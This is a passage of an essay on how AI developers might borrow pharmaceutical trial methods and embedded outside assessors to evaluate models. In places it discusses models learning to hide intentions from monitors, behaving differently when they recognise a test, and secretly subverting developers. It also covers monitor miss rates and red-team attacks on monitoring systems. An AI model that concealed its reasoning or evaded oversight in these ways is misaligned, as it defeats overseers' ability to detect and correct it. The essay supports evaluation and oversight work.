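The division is less strict than it sounds, because drug statisticians influence one part of the product, the dose. An AI developer has a similar choice when it decides how strict to make a safeguard. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones at one setting, and 99% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones at a stricter setting. For every million harmless requests, the stricter setting wrongly blocks 50,000 instead of 10,000. A methods group that didn't invent the filter could still measure this trade-off at several settings, with margins of error, much as drug statisticians compare several doses.

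A measure can become unreliable once staff use it as a training target. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks innocent to a monitor, the model may learn to hide its intentions. The nearest pharmaceutical case is a surrogate such as amyloid, which a drug can reduce without helping the patient. The methods group would need some influence over which measures staff may use this way.

### Secrecy

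Drug companies can discuss statistics with competitors because the intellectual property is the medicine, according to Devenport and colleagues, who advise statisticians to settle first what they can share without a confidentiality agreement. Some joint projects, such as agreeing on terms for interim analyses, need no company data.

Evidence about an AI model can itself be commercially valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the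 conclusion as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Readers therefore learned the conclusion but could not check most of the reasons for it.

Other methods are easier to share. The table is a rough sorting, and a developer might reasonably disagree about some rows.

| Method or material | How much can developers share? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sample sizes, margins of error, templates for test plans | Nearly everything | They contain no information about a particular model |
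| Ways of checking AI graders | Most of it | Others can use the procedure without seeing the test questions |
| Elicitation techniques | Some | They can also help customers, competitors and attackers get more out of a model |
| Alignment training | Some | A model that follows instructions better is a better product, but competitors' models would be safer too |
| Test questions | Little | Leaks spoil the test, and some questions describe dangerous work |
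| Records of how AI speeds up research | Little | They show competitors how the company works |

Developers could share more by releasing only summaries, as the side-effect coalition did. For example, five AI developers could each report how far their scores fell when reviewers removed successes achieved by cheating. This would show whether cheating was a common problem without revealing any test questions. It wouldn't work when the summary itself must stay secret, as a measure of research speed might. Secrecy therefore limits what a methods group can discuss with outsiders, but still allows them to discuss a lot.

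### Pace

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. Most of the tasks involve software.

Methodologists in drug companies may allow three years or more for a method to be adopted. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can manage would double ten times in three years, an increase of about a thousandfold. If a group began its plan when models could manage one-hour tasks, it would finish when they could manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but even one year of it would bring a tenfold increase.

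One objection is that models may be improving more slowly at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google released about use inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is a good reason not to use METR's figures to forecast what models will do in an office. It does less to reduce evaluators' workload, because they have to test each new model however useful it is at work.

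*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, so are the models' horizons, and the ratio between any two horizons does not change. An error that affected only the longest tasks could still distort the trend, and the reanalysis lacked the data to rule one out.

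Rapid progress also makes tests of AI models less useful, whereas a depression scale still works after a company invents a better antidepressant. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its latest set of tasks had relatively few that the newest models could not do. In March, Cotra (2026) reported the effect on METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish the model from many weaker or stronger ones. Anthropic had released it only two and a half months after the previous version.

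### A careful trial of older models

A randomised trial with 153 novices shows how much time careful work can take. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped people with little laboratory experience do work resembling the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, but only 77, chosen at random, could also use AI models. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instructions on how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

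Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

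The result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks were much harder than expected, so they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Many participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

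The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and had GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Opus 4.1 for the last four days. The paper appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. At METR's November rate, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about four and a half in that period, although progress on software tasks need not mean equal progress in laboratory advice. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from the latest models.

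Even after those models are replaced, the next team can reuse their tasks and blinded assessment, and can plan its sample size around the 6.6% success rate that people achieved without AI.

### Preparing methods in advance

Drug researchers sometimes have to work fast too, and one way they do this is to settle most of a trial's design before they know which drug it will test. A master protocol sets up one structure for studying several treatments or diseases. According to *The Evolving Role of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Fu and Xia, 2026), the treatments in such a trial can share a control group, and researchers can add or drop treatments as the trial runs. If a developer wanted to test three models with 76 people per group, three separate trials would need 456 people, while one trial with a shared control group would need 304. If a model joined later, the researchers would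 also have to recruit some new people to the control group, because the internet and people's skills change over time.

AGILE, a platform for early trials of COVID-19 treatments, did this during the pandemic. Ewings, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design during a pandemic*, describe how the team applied its general design to the drug molnupiravir:

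1. Clinicians chose four doses and agreed that the drug should add about 20 percentage points to the risk of a serious side effect. More than 30 points was unacceptable.
2. The trial enrolled patients in groups of six, with four receiving the drug and two standard care. The comparison was necessary because symptoms of COVID-19 could look like side effects.
3. After each group, a statistical model updated the estimated risk at every dose. It excluded any dose with a 25% or greater chance of adding 30 points or more.
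4. The next group received whichever permitted dose was most likely to add between 15 and 25 points.

The team had worked out the general design and tested it in simulations before finalising the protocol for molnupiravir. The team then tried 625 combinations of the remaining settings, which took nearly eight hours on one computer. In further simulations, the chosen version of the design picked the right dose between 50% and 66% of the time, depending on how quickly the risk rose with the dose. That success rate is modest, but the trial was planned for only about 30 patients.

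AGILE depended on its people as much as on its design. Fellowships paid for two experienced methodologists to support trials like this one. The methodologists trained the trials unit's statisticians, who had little experience with such designs, and gave them the code. The team also published the code, and found that later uses took less time. AGILE's methodologists worked in universities rather than in a company's methods group, but the trial had the same division between people who develop a method and people who run the trial.

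METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that suits this approach. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Evaluators could repeat the task with later models and get an answer in days instead of months. However, the pilot used only one task, which may become too easy.

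AI developers can therefore prepare the random assignment, the grading and the analysis before a model exists, but they will have to keep replacing the tasks. They also know less about their next product than AGILE's team did. The team could assume that a higher dose would never be safer, which is true of most drugs, but evaluators have no equally dependable rule about how the next model will behave.

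AI development moves too fast to copy the pharmaceutical timetable, but that pace strengthens the case for having a methods group. When a developer has a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, nobody has time to invent a method then. Fu and Xia note that adaptive trial designs spread slowly until regulators encouraged them. A methods group at an AI developer would have less encouragement from regulators.

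### Could AI do the work instead?

If AI can do research, a developer might not need human methodologists for long. METR tested this by asking models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR also rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile without knowing where METR set the bar, but they suggest that models are improving rapidly from a low level.

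The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with a wider range of tasks. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

AI can already do much of the labour under human direction. In the reanalysis of METR's time horizons, AI wrote almost all the code, and the author developed the ideas for the analysis with it. A methods group could similarly use AI to write a second version of its testing software or to simulate a study thousands of times. The group would probably need fewer programmers than a drug company's, but its senior members would still have to decide which questions were worth asking.

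AI developers would also have to decide how far to trust a model's help in designing tests. If a developer uses one of its models to design tests for the next, that model may have the same blind spots as the one being tested. A drug company doesn't have this problem because the drug being tested plays no part in designing the trial. Using another company's model would reduce the risk, but the two models may still have similar weaknesses because companies train on much of the same text.

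AI could speed up model development more than evaluation design. Suppose it cuts the time to build a model from six months to three, while designing a good evaluation still takes people four months. Evaluators who used to finish two months early would now finish a month late. For now, this is a reason to hire more methodologists. If models can eventually design evaluations as well as people do, the case for a large human group will weaken, though the company will still need someone outside the model's development team to check those evaluations.

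### The product

A drug company sells a fixed compound for a stated use. Schons notes in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* that companies must run new studies when they change a drug, and that even a generic copy needs evidence that the earlier results still apply. AI developers, by contrast, update their models often, and customers use the same model to write poems, give medical advice and control other software.

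Schons proposes narrowing the permitted uses until tests can cover them. That could work for a model that only summarises hospital records, but a frontier developer would find it hard to accept, because most of its customers pay for a model that can do many different things.

Cost makes the problem worse. In one of Schons's examples, a developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could misuse its model. It would need about 3,000 attempts at roughly $1 million each, or $3 billion in total. Schons puts this at about 100 times the cost of a Phase 3 trial. If the developer replaced the model three months later, it would have to start again unless it could show that the old evidence still applied.

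AI developers could partly address this problem by adapting the rule for generic drugs. A methods group could define in advance how much an updated model may differ from the old one before the company has to repeat its most expensive tests. Staff would then run a smaller set of tests on each update. These tests would catch large changes more reliably than rare failures, since 300 attempts without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about 1%.

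The pharmaceutical model fits misuse by third parties less well. Ordinary drug trials are not designed to find out how someone might use a drug to harm others. Schons writes that drug development has little or no history of harm to people other than the customers, though this overlooks antibiotic resistance and the illegal resale of opioids. Unlike side effects, attackers also look for ways around safeguards, so AI developers have to take their methods for studying misuse from security work. They could still include security specialists in a methods group, since Devenport and colleagues already want drug companies' groups to include non-statisticians.

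The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A drug molecule works the same way in a trial as it does at home. Patients may take their pills more reliably in a trial, but a company can study this by following ordinary patients after approval. An AI developer can also monitor ordinary use, but a model that has learned to behave well when observed may recognise the monitoring too.

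Blinding is the best method pharmaceutical trials offer for keeping a subject's expectations from affecting the result, and evaluators can try to blind a model by making the test look like ordinary work. But a model, unlike a typical patient, may have learned from published descriptions of the tests. Publishing methods helps other researchers find mistakes, but it may also help later models recognise the test.

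Trial statistics offers no correction for this, but the organisational lesson still applies, because a developer with no reliable method has a greater need for people whose job is to find one.

### The purpose of the evidence

Devenport and colleagues justify methods groups mainly by their effect on the "speed, efficiency, and probability of success" of drug development. Staff who evaluate AI models also save time by clearing a safe model quickly, but they may have to produce evidence against a release that the rest of the company wants.

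Drug statisticians deliver bad news too, and their groups count plans for stopping hopeless trials among their successes. But stopping such a trial usually saves the company money. Suppose finishing a trial would cost $40 million and the drug has a 5% chance of a success worth $500 million. The expected return is $25 million, so stopping saves $15 million on average. An AI developer evaluating a finished model has already spent the training budget. If it withholds the model because of a bad result, it loses the expected sales, and much of the harm prevented would have fallen on other people.

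Drug companies also have a stronger incentive to measure carefully than AI developers testing for dangerous abilities. A drug company has to show that its drug works. If a poor choice of measure lowers the chance of detecting a real benefit from 90% to 40%, trials of an effective drug would fail 60% of the time, so the company has a strong reason to pay for a better measure. In a test for dangerous abilities, an equally poor measure would miss a real danger 60% of the time, and the developer would benefit because it could then release the model.

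AI developers have some incentive to take safety tests seriously. A developer that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits, new laws and the loss of its customers, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after bad results. Roche accepted a less flattering analysis of its drug, but it still had to satisfy regulators, and the change hardly reduced its chance of success. Neither case shows that staff can regularly insist on better tests when those tests make a profitable release less likely.

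The best reply comes from drug trials in which the sponsor has to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than an agreed margin. An imprecise result counts against the sponsor because it can't rule out a difference larger than the margin. An AI developer could similarly require evidence that a model at most doubles novices' success rate at a dangerous task.

The biology trial would have failed that test. Participants with AI completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as those without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the completion rate. If AI made no difference, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. Under this rule, a developer that wanted to release its model would have a reason to pay for the larger trial or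 find a more sensitive measure.

In drug development, the company has to agree such a margin with a regulator that can reject a weak result. An AI developer could set its own margin, but it could also relax it after seeing the cost of recruiting 920 people.

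## Can outside assessors supply the independence an internal group lacks?

If an AI developer relaxes a safety margin because the necessary trial would cost too much, its methods group can object only to the people who pay its salaries. Outside assessors don't work for those people and can often publish what they find, but they know only what the company shows them.

### What insiders see and outsiders can say

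Employees can follow a model through training, read colleagues' messages about it, and hear about a problem before anyone has written it up. Outsiders usually see far less. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, including tests of GPT-5 for deception and hacking. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Outsiders also learn little from such tests about whether the company's monitoring covers every model its staff use, or how the company responds to a warning.

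Readers have more reason to believe outside assessors than internal ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took that name in February 2025, says outsiders can also choose which risks to test without a conflict of interest. A company can run its tests honestly and still leave out the one most likely to embarrass it. Even so, the institute thought the science was too new for outsiders to certify a model as safe.

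Employees who find a flaw may be able to fix it but not to publicise it, especially at a company that dismissed three safety researchers in October after a dispute over their outside contacts. Outside assessors may be able to publicise a flaw, but they need someone inside the company to fix it. METR's *Updates* lists a 2025 review of how OpenAI tested the risks of gpt-oss, its freely downloadable models. METR recommended changes and reported how OpenAI followed them up. This is close to the work of a methods group, but the review covered only one set of experiments.

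### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI gave each of the four organisations in its November 2026 pilot a different focus.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
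| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

Transluce will study the tests themselves, so its task is the closest to evaluation methodology. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke models to do so, that models have not tried to during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around claims like these, which outsiders can verify or disprove. Stating the claims first has some of the benefits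 of pre-specification, because neither side can quietly change the question later.

But the claims depend on one another. Suppose a model makes three independent attempts at subversion during internal use. If the monitors catch half of all attempts, the chance that they miss all three is 0.5³, or about 13%. If they catch only a tenth, it is 0.9³, or about 73%. So a clean record means little until Apollo has established what share of attempts the monitors would catch.

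Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the working conditions. From early December, Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw recorded reasoning, selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and safety-case documents. They can also run some of their own tests. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

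The assessors will work on OpenAI's premises and devices. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI and can then appeal to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

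OpenAI's rules for the pilot also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which generally make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. An assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient. An organisation can have a similar conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot closely resembles contract work. Such work could still make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI than an assessment written mainly for the public.

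### What the assessors can publish

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both assessors can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to disclose an assessment's limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

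In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a monitoring gap that someone could exploit. It makes less sense for a badly designed evaluation, because the public might then hear about the flaw only after OpenAI has released a model based on the result.

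If an employee tells Apollo something important in an interview, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' mistakes, but readers who learn of a refusal can't tell whether the statement was false or just embarrassing.

The most important restriction may be that Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The main argument for embedding assessors is that some of the worst risks arise before release, as in the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce had found the problem in one of those internal models a month earlier, it could have told OpenAI and the board committee, which will receive an unredacted report, but it could not have told the public.

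### Is this the access Altman promised?

On 12 September, Sam Altman said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Several AI safety researchers told NPR that the pilot falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

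What outside assessors learn can depend on who chooses the people they interview. Suppose five of 100 employees know about a serious flaw in an evaluation. If the assessors pick 20 employees at random, they have about a 68% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, the chance could be zero, even if nobody intends to hide anything, because managers tend to suggest the people who know the official procedure best.

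OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. This is a fair defence of starting small, since OpenAI is letting outsiders see some of its most valuable secrets, but it doesn't answer the charge that Altman promised more. Transluce itself says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, which largely confirms the charge.

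Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment but is glad it exists, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly does meet that promise.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo believed OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might therefore not be able to reach a definite conclusion. Apollo could make this complaint while the pilot was still running, which suggests its right to describe the limits on its work has some practical value.

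### Outside reviews at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has a longer record of letting outsiders review its reasoning. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage by its models, the company provided unredacted internal documents, answered METR's questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

A later review found the kind of mistake a methods group should catch. To assess the risks of AI that automates research, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Sample size alone can matter a good deal. If none of the 20 randomly chosen employees in a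 hypothetical survey thought a model could replace a junior researcher, up to about 14% of the whole staff might still think so.

A methodologist on Anthropic's staff, though not independent, could have pointed out the survey's small sample and vague question before it went out. METR's review came out about three months after the date of the report, but METR could publish its objection whether or not Anthropic accepted it.

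METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next report, from August. This time METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. As an outsider, METR had enough access to accept Anthropic's overall conclusion and still dispute an important part of it.

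In October, Anthropic went further by announcing employee-like access for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has also given up the right to veto METR's reports and can redact only information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

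On paper, this is much closer to what Altman promised than OpenAI's pilot is. Its value will depend on how Anthropic uses the redaction categories. Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information when it cut much of the evidence from METR's November assessment of research speed. But the category for details of how a company builds its models could cover much of the same material.

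Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture may test that rule. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled way exists to fund independent evaluation. METR, by comparison, reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

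Both companies have also let outsiders attack their monitoring systems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's in early 2026, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's later that year with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. They are probably the best evidence that short, narrow visits can be useful, because finding a vulnerability is valuable even if the visitors see nothing else.

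Google DeepMind's publicly known arrangements are less developed. Its technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes outside groups testing the model with their own methods, which is closer to OpenAI's older testing than to an embedded assessment. METR's list of updates, which does not cover all its work, includes reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI but none at Google DeepMind.

### What the law requires

No law yet gives outside assessors the access METR has at Anthropic. The rules and proposals range from requiring companies to disclose outside testing to having government staff work inside them.

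| Rule or proposal | What it would mean for outside evaluators | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign agree to independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions | In use; signing is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far these were involved | In force since January 2026 |
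| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies | Discussion draft in the US Congress |
| Dario Amodei's plan | Frontier developers would need outside testing and evaluators inside the company | Proposal from Anthropic's chief executive |

The EU Code offers companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. It calls for outside evaluators unless a company's model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the Code's process, or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable in a field with few experts, but it gives companies little reason to help train more of them.

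California's SB 53 requires disclosure rather than an evaluation, so a developer could apparently comply while making little use of outside assessors. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both SB 53 and the EU Code, OpenAI bases its reasons for accepting a risk partly on recommendations from outside experts "as available and appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

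*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place evaluators in companies, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft has one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and by then developers will probably have replaced their current models several times.

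Amodei set out a similar plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which would require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. The plan would bind Anthropic's competitors too, which would remove some of the disadvantage of being the only company to let outsiders in. Until Congress acts, though, each company can choose its own assessors and change their terms.

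### How assessors compare with drug trial committees and regulators

A data monitoring committee is the closest pharmaceutical counterpart to an embedded assessor, because it sees confidential results while the work is under way. The FDA is the closest counterpart to the regulator that Amodei and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors want.

| | Who appoints and pays? | What do they see? | Can they publish? | Can they stop anything? |
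|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI selects them; Transluce takes no fee | Selected models, records and staff | Yes, after redactions; Transluce can't report on internal-only models | No, but Transluce can go to the board committee, which can stop a release |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR, which raises its own funds | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Yes, with redactions in set categories | Anthropic has announced no such power |
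| Data monitoring committee | Usually the sponsor | Interim results for each group of patients | Not during the trial | It recommends; the sponsor normally decides |
| FDA | The government, with much of the cost of drug reviews covered by company fees | The full application and the trial sites | Yes, for approved drugs, without trade secrets | Yes, it can halt a trial or refuse approval |

The FDA's funding shows that a reviewer can take money from industry without losing its independence. A drug company pays the fee but can't take its application to a more lenient agency. AI assessors are in nearly the reverse position. Transluce takes no fee, but it needs OpenAI's agreement to return in 2027, and the two have not settled the details. An assessor that publishes a harsh report may lose the next invitation to another assessor. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by letting the board committee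 choose the assessors, or by giving them fixed terms of several years.

The two kinds of assessor differ more in what they can see. A data monitoring committee knows more about the interim results than the sponsor does, but an AI assessor almost always knows less than the developer, which ran the tests and decides which records to share.

Outside assessors have more freedom to publish than a data monitoring committee, and they need it because public criticism may be the only consequence for an AI developer that ignores them. A committee can keep its advice confidential because the FDA will examine the trial later, and a sponsor that ignored a warning may have to explain why.

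Neither a data monitoring committee nor an embedded assessor can normally stop the work on its own authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, though it has no publicly known staff of its own. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI's restructuring agreements require the company to consider only its mission when making safety decisions, and the committee helps enforce this. Transluce's unredacted report will give the committee evidence that OpenAI's staff did not write. A six-week visit can't provide that for every model, and when Transluce leaves, OpenAI will lose much of Transluce's experience, as drug companies do when they rely on consultants.

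## How could an AI developer set up such a group?

After outside assessors leave, a permanent methods group could keep using what they taught the company. Its value would depend on where its members sit, who manages them and what happens when somebody rejects their advice. Nobody seems to have compared the options at an AI developer, so any choice rests on drug companies' experience, proposals by AI governance researchers and some guesswork.

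### Four designs

Consider a developer with four model teams and enough money for 12 methodologists.

The developer could put three of its 12 methodologists in each team, where they would hear about problems before anyone wrote them down. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. A methodologist on the team could start building such an evaluation the day a failure appeared, but the team's manager would also want help with the next launch. If launches took up 90% of their time, the 12 methodologists together would do little more methods work than one person working full time. They might also hesitate to criticise a test that their own manager wanted to finish.

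A single central group would have its own manager, who could protect its time. If 12 people each spent one day a week on consultations, they would still do nearly as much methods work as ten people working on it full time. But they could solve problems that nobody has, and model teams might consult them too late, a complaint American methodologists made about drug project teams.

The developer could also lend its methodologists to model teams. Each would spend four months a year with a team and eight in the central group, so every team would have one at any time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a four-month placement should be long enough to include a release. The head of the methods group would still decide the methodologists' pay and promotion,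 which would make it easier for them to give a model team bad news.

A methodologist who helped design a test should not assess it. Gomez and colleagues raise the same problem with auditors who come from safety teams, and suggest a cooling-off period before these auditors audit anything they helped design. In a methods group with placements, a colleague from the central group could write the assessment instead.

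Lastly, the developer could create an evaluation division, separate from research, that runs the tests itself. This would give evaluators the most independence, but the division would need its own engineers and computing power, and model teams might tell it less. It would also have release deadlines, so work on methods could again come second.

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

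| Design | Knowledge of real problems | Protected time | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread among model teams | High | Low | Low | Fast within a team, slow between teams | Low |
| One central group | Low unless teams ask early | High | Medium | Slow to hear of a problem, fast to spread a solution | Medium |
| Central group with placements | High | Medium | Medium | Fast at both, but people need time to settle in | Medium |
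| Separate division | Medium | Low near a release | High | Slow | High |

Placements look like the best choice for most developers. Drug companies offer only a partial precedent, because the Statistical Innovation Community has proposed letting people move between project and innovation roles but hasn't shown that this works. If research leaders regularly overrule evaluators, a separate division may be worth its higher cost. A developer with one model team might start with two or three people, and most of these distinctions would hardly matter for a group that small.

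### Three lines of defence

Whichever design a company chooses, it would still need risk managers and auditors. Many companies, especially banks, organise them in what they call three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains how this could work at an AI developer:

- The first line builds the product and manages its risks. At an AI developer, this means research leads, product managers and the executives above them.
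- The second line helps the first to manage risk, and also monitors and challenges it. It usually consists of risk, legal and compliance staff.
- The third line is internal audit, a team that checks the work of the other two and reports to the board instead of to management.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew of this arrangement said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also notes that it can create a false sense of security, because each line may rely on the others.

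A methods group does a different job from a risk manager or an auditor. In the earlier example, the test's margin of error was larger than it seemed because the questions came in groups. A risk manager would check that the biology team had run the test and compared the score with the threshold. An auditor might look at a sample of reports months later and tell the board whether staff had followed the company's procedure. Both could accept the wrong margin if the team had followed the procedure to calculate it. The methods group should notice that the procedure is wrong and correct the software that everyone uses.

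A methods group would overlap with the second line, whose duties, according to Schuett, include specialist advice, templates and training. The main difference is that the second line also monitors people. Staff who expect a consultation to end in a report to management have a reason to hide half-finished work, but that is the stage at which a methodologist can help most. Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to existing safety and governance teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

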